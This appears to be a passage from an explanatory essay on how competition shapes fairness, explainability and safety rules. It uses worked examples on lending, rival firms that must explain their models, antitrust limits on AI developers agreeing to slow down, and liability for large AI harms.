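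Cohen and colleagues find that moving the prices charged to different groups somewhat closer together can raise total welfare, but moving them too close can hurt both the seller and its customers. Suppose a seller with no running costs serves two groups of 100 people each. In group A, the most that people would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Group B is poorer. The seller would charge group A $50, and half of the group would buy.

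| Most that anyone in group B would pay | Seller's best price for B | Best equal price for both groups | Buyers in group B | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | $28.57 | 50 → 29 | $3,500 → $2,857 |
| $25 | $12.50 | $50 | 50 → 0 | $3,125 → $2,500 |

In the first case, equal prices hurt group B, but the number of buyers in group A rises from 50 to 71, and the product's total value to its buyers rises by 6%. In the second, the seller earns more by giving up sales to group B than by lowering the price for everyone. Group A pays the same as before, no one in group B buys the product, and the seller's profit falls by 20%.

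Competition changes who pays for a rule that makes a lender charge everyone the same interest rate. Suppose lenders break even at 10% on loans to one group and 14% on loans to an equally large, riskier group. If the rule binds only one lender and it charges everyone 12%, a rival can offer the safer group 11% and take all of them. The first lender then loses money on the riskier borrowers it has left and has to raise its rate to 14%, which is what they would have paid without the rule.

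If every lender has to charge both groups the same rate, 12% is sustainable. Safer borrowers pay two points more, riskier borrowers pay two points less, and lenders still break even. The rule can fail again if lenders find other ways to avoid the riskier group, such as by not advertising to them.

A rule that binds every firm can still do harm if it is too blunt. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) reports a simulation of five competing lenders whose regulator taxes them to encourage fairer pricing. A simple tax made the market fairer but cut profits, and the welfare score fell to 0.392, from about 0.415 without regulation. A more flexible tax, learned through trial and error by a program acting as the regulator, raised the score to 0.477. A real regulator couldn't experiment on lenders so freely, so the higher score is closer to what a very well-informed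 regulator might achieve.

### Rivals that must explain their models

Explanation rules affect competition differently, because customers may value explanations when they choose between firms. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two rival firms. A customer's gain from buying, apart from a fixed amount, is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

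Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The explanation level ξ runs from 0 (no explanation) to 1 (a full one). The distance |x − e| measures how badly the firm's style of explanation suits the customer, and t is how much a bad fit matters. Explanations cost the firms nothing and don't make their models less accurate.

If customers mainly care about quality, the explanation level doesn't affect profits. Both firms are then willing to explain their models at whatever level the regulator recommends, and making that level compulsory adds nothing.

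The result is different if customers choose mainly by explanation and the firms explain in different ways. Fuller explanations suit everybody, so the two products become closer substitutes and the firms have to cut their prices. If both must explain at level ξ, each charges t(1 − ξ) and sells to half the customers. Its profit per customer in the market is

t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β)

The second term is what the firm spends on quality, and β measures how expensive quality is. Suppose t is $144 and the firm spends $1 on quality.

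| Explanation level | Price | Profit per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $72.00 | $35.00 |
| 90% | $14.40 | $6.20 |
| 98% | $2.88 | $0.44 |
| 100% | $0 | −$1.00 |

At full explanation, both firms lose money and leave the market, which hurts customers too. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that requiring full explanations can make everyone worse off. But in this example the firms break even at an explanation level of 98.6%, and total welfare rises with the level up to that point. Without regulation, the firms would choose 97.2%. The model is therefore an argument against requiring the last few percent of explanation. US lenders usually give four or five reasons for a refusal, which is probably far below that level.

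Mohammadi and colleagues also report that the market has no stable outcome if the compulsory level of explanation is high and both firms explain in the same way. The formula for customers' gains doesn't seem to support this. If both firms must offer the same explanation at the same level, a given customer gains the same from it at either firm, so it can't affect which firm the customer chooses, whatever level the regulator sets.

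In the model, every customer buys something and compares explanations before choosing, but lenders give explanations mainly to applicants they have already refused. A lender therefore can't attract many customers by explaining refusals well, and may do the minimum unless a rule requires more. If making a credit model explainable also makes it less accurate, a lender that does this when its rivals don't will approve more of the applicants they rejected, as lender A did.

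### How managers say they would respond

These models assume that firms calculate the most profitable response. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, instead ran an online experiment with more than a thousand US managers. They showed randomly chosen participants information about different AI regulations and then asked about their plans.

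Managers who read about regulation considered safety, privacy, bias and transparency more important, but were less willing to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side, and less on training staff to use AI or buying AI software.

The lower spending on AI partly fits Fu and colleagues' prediction that a fairness rule reduces investment in accuracy. But a manager who plans to buy less software may not plan to use a less accurate model, and the extra money for strategy might pay for better testing. The experiment measured managers' intentions, which may change once they see what rivals do, particularly if those rivals keep adopting AI.

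### Why AI developers can't simply agree to slow down

An AI developer that holds back alone faces much the same problem as lender A. Suppose two developers each earn $100 million a week, and a new model would raise a developer's sales by 10%. If both delay their new models by six weeks, each loses $60 million. If only one delays, it loses the same $60 million and might also lose 5% of its existing customers to its rival for a year, which would move another $260 million in sales to the rival. A delay like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026 therefore costs a developer much less if its competitors delay too.

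The simplest solution would be for developers to agree on a delay, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements among rivals to limit what they sell. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Developers would be making a similar argument if they said that competition makes AI unsafe.

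The risk has already led to a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Chatbot subscribers filed it on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

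Each developer can lawfully delay its own model, and several developers can lawfully make similar decisions if they haven't agreed to do so. Developers can also generally publish safety research and lobby for a law that would bind all of them. An antitrust waiver matters more for a joint decision, such as a promise by each company to pause if the others do. Without one, even discussing launch dates could give plaintiffs evidence of an illegal agreement.

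A broad waiver would have its own dangers, because firms can also agree to do less for safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A waiver limited to testing methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour would be harder to abuse than one covering prices or launch dates. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

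Voluntary commitments avoid some of the legal risk by requiring less. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, along with six countries. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). But the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google and Meta didn't sign. Sharing alerts is a small burden for a company, so most signatories have reason to keep that promise whatever their rivals do, but they would be much more tempted to break a promise to delay a profitable model.

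### What could make firms bear the cost

A rule that applies to all firms is the most direct way to deal with competitive pressure, because it removes much of the disadvantage of acting first. Firms also don't need to make an agreement with each other. In lending, such a rule could also settle how much accuracy a lender must give up for fairness, a question Upstart and its monitor never resolved.

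A rule puts a firm at less of a disadvantage when it covers more of the firm's competitors. In the three-lender example, a lender loses 13.4% of its profit if the rule applies to it alone, 9.6% if it applies to two lenders and 6.2% if it applies to all three. Leaving out one competitor therefore preserves about half of the disadvantage. US rules on AI would have a similar weakness if foreign developers could serve the same customers without following them. A common rule can also be badly designed, as the simulated tax on lenders was.

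Extra sales can cover the cost of safety measures that benefit the buyer. The developer in the earlier example earns about $5.2 billion a year. If it spends half of that on running its models, a filter that adds 1% to the running cost costs $26 million a year. The developer can recover that by increasing sales by 1%, which seems possible if business customers want a model that is harder to misuse. To make up for the $320 million in sales it would lose if it alone delayed by six weeks, it would need about 6% more sales for a year.

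Customer demand gives firms less reason to make a model safe when customers can't judge its safety, or when most of the harm would fall on other people. A company that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions has little reason to pay extra to stop strangers from using the same model to plan an attack.

Liability can give a developer a reason to prevent harm to outsiders even if its customers don't care, because the developer expects to pay for the damage. It also reduces the advantage a rival gains by being unsafe. Under the negligence standard, courts can weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, so measured safety costs could become evidence, much as lost accuracy does in a dispute over a fairer lending model. A developer might then find it hard to defend leaving out a filter that adds 1% to its computing.

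Liability works less well for the largest harms because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million a year to remove the risk, although that would prevent five times as much expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers also have limited funds and little data on such events. The case for a common rule is therefore stronger for risks of this size than the case for relying on lawsuits or customers.
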